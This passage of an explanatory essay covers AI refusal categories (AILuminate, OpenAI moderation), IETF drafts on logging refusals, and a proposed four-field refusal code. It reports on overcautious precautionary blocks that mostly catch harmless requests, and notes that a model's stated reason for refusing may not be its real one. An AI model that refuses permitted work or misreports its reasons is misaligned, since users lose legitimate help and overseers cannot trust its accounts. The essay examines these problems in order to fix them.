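The list of categories comes with a standard for judging whether a reply is acceptable, and more than 24,000 test prompts in each language. MLCommons intends the results to guide developers, inform buyers and support policymakers. Nobody has to use the categories in a refusal, and a person whose request fails usually doesn't see them.

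Developers' own lists have similar names but different boundaries. OpenAI has three self-harm categories in its moderation service, and they don't line up with AILuminate's single one. (The texts are invented.)

| Text | AILuminate, "suicide and self-harm" | OpenAI's moderation categories |
|---|---|---|
| A model's description of a character in a novel who injures herself | Acceptable, because a reply may describe self-harm | May count as "self-harm", which includes content that depicts it |
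| A user's statement that she plans to hurt herself | No verdict, because the standard judges replies | "self-harm/intent" |
| A model's encouragement to a user to injure herself | Unacceptable | "self-harm" and "self-harm/instructions" |

A deployer who received the bare label "self-harm" could not tell whether it meant a scene in a novel or a person in danger. The differences are reasonable because AILuminate tests whether a model does harm, whereas a deployer who moderates a forum may want to find posts by people who need help. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a reply that AILuminate would count as good behaviour might appear in a deployer's log as a hazard.

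Categories can also change meaning when another company adopts them. Akka, a software firm, uses AILuminate's categories as machine-readable tags for its own tests. Akka's *Hazard reference* puts defamation under nonviolent crimes, but it is a separate category in AILuminate. Two deployers could therefore report different numbers of nonviolent crimes from identical replies, even though both use a tag that begins with "ailuminate".

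The standard could also make warnings less informative. A reply with medical, legal, financial or electoral advice is acceptable if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is accurate, and unacceptable without one. A model that followed this rule would add a disclaimer to all such advice, making it another standing notice. However, medical disclaimers had nearly disappeared by 2025, which suggests that few models followed the rule.

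A hazard category used as a refusal code identifies the suspected harm, but not whether the request was prohibited or only close to something prohibited. Hazard lists also have no category for refusals caused by a missing tool or by a deployer's choice of subject. No published study appears to have tested whether the categories change how deployers or users interpret a refusal.

### Proposals from 2026

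Several people proposed more direct solutions in 2026, mostly as Internet-Drafts. These are working documents for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, so a draft does not necessarily have the support of the IETF or any AI company. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) is the draft closest to the subject. It defines how to record an AI system's refusal in an audit trail, using an existing design for signed statements and receipts, so that an outsider can verify the record later. It specifies the content of the record but leaves the technical format open. An earlier version, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, added events for appeals, a receipt for the user and an optional list of risk categories.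 The October version is an individual submission that no IETF group has adopted, and it expires in April 2027.

A signed record would partly answer Singh. It could prove when a company logged a refusal, what reason it logged, and that nobody altered the entry afterwards, but not that the logged reason was the real one. And if the categories were optional, nobody might be able to compare two companies' records, even if both were verifiable.

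In *AADP*, Saha (2026) proposes public registries for verdicts, reason codes and obligation types. A registry gives every program one place to look up a code and makes it harder for two companies to give the same name different meanings. *AADP* is a draft dated September 2026 and expires in March 2027.

The proposal that has got furthest concerns web servers rather than AI. Servers sometimes refuse a request when nothing is wrong, for example when a browser tries to load a page before anyone has clicked on it. Many then send the code 503, "Service Unavailable". According to *The Preliminary Request Denied HTTP Status Code* (Nottingham, 2026), operators who see a spike in that code tend to conclude that their server has a problem. The draft therefore defines a separate code for deliberate refusals. An IETF working group has adopted it and intends it to become a standard.

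Deployers make the same mistake when they take a safety block for a technical fault. Nottingham's remedy is to give one cause its own code, but the name has been hard to settle. In April it was "Preliminary Request Denied", which described the type of request. By November Nottingham had changed it to "Purpose Declined", for a request that the server denies because of its declared purpose.

None of these drafts sets the wording of the notice users read. Kamimura's receipt comes closest, but it is mainly for verification.

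### What a minimal common code would contain

A useful refusal code needs to record only the facts that change what a deployer or user should do, and four fields would cover most of them.

| Field | Possible values | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Who declined | Model, safety filter, deployer's instructions | Blaming the developer for a bank's rule about pasta |
| Why | Unable, outside this product's subject, precaution, prohibited, not given | Taking a precaution for an accusation, or a policy for a missing tool |
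| What the user got | Nothing, a partial answer, another model's answer | Taking a weakened or substituted answer for the full one |
| What follows for the account | Nothing, may count towards a review | Giving up a harmless question for fear of a ban |

The "why" field matters most because each value points to a different next step for the user, such as connecting a tool, trying another product or rewording the question. The hazard category could be an optional field for deployers. It should include the name and version of the list it comes from, since "self-harm" alone is ambiguous.

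"Mistake" can't be one of the values, because a system that detected its mistake would have answered. The developer could instead publish how often each value is wrong, which Anthropic hints at by charging for some categories and not others. "Not given" should also be a value, because a developer that doesn't know the reason, or needs to keep it secret, would otherwise have to pick a false one.

To meet Singh's objection, each value should commit the sender to something others can check. If the code is "unable" because a tool is missing, the same request should work once the user connects the tool, and any deployer can test that. If the code is "precaution", an auditor who samples those blocks should find many harmless requests. If the account field is "nothing", the company shouldn't later cite that refusal as a reason to close the account. Only the company and its auditors could routinely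 verify that last commitment, but a user who lost her account would have the notice as evidence.

The code would also have to cover trained refusals, or it would miss most of what users experience. The model could fill in the fields itself, though it would sometimes get them wrong, or a second program could read and label each reply. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5's labels closely matched those of human coders, so automatically labelling the reasons given in a reply seems feasible. Since a stated reason may not be the real one, the "why" field should show whether its value comes from a system log or only from the model's own words.

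Each combination of values would also need a standard message, which deployers would display in the reply. For the biology teacher, it might be: "The developer's safety filter blocked this as a precaution. Most requests blocked this way are harmless. You may reword it, and this block won't count against your account." A developer could make that last promise for school biology but not for weapons. The message also doesn't reveal which phrase triggered the filter.

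Some people will probably misread that sentence. In the best format that Wintle and colleagues tested, a third of readings still missed the intended range, even though participants only had to interpret a number printed next to a phrase. Before anyone makes the wording a standard, developers, deployers and users should therefore test it by labelling the same refusals, as described earlier. Nottingham could rename a code after seven months because it was still a draft, but a misleading name is much harder to change once thousands of programs depend on it.
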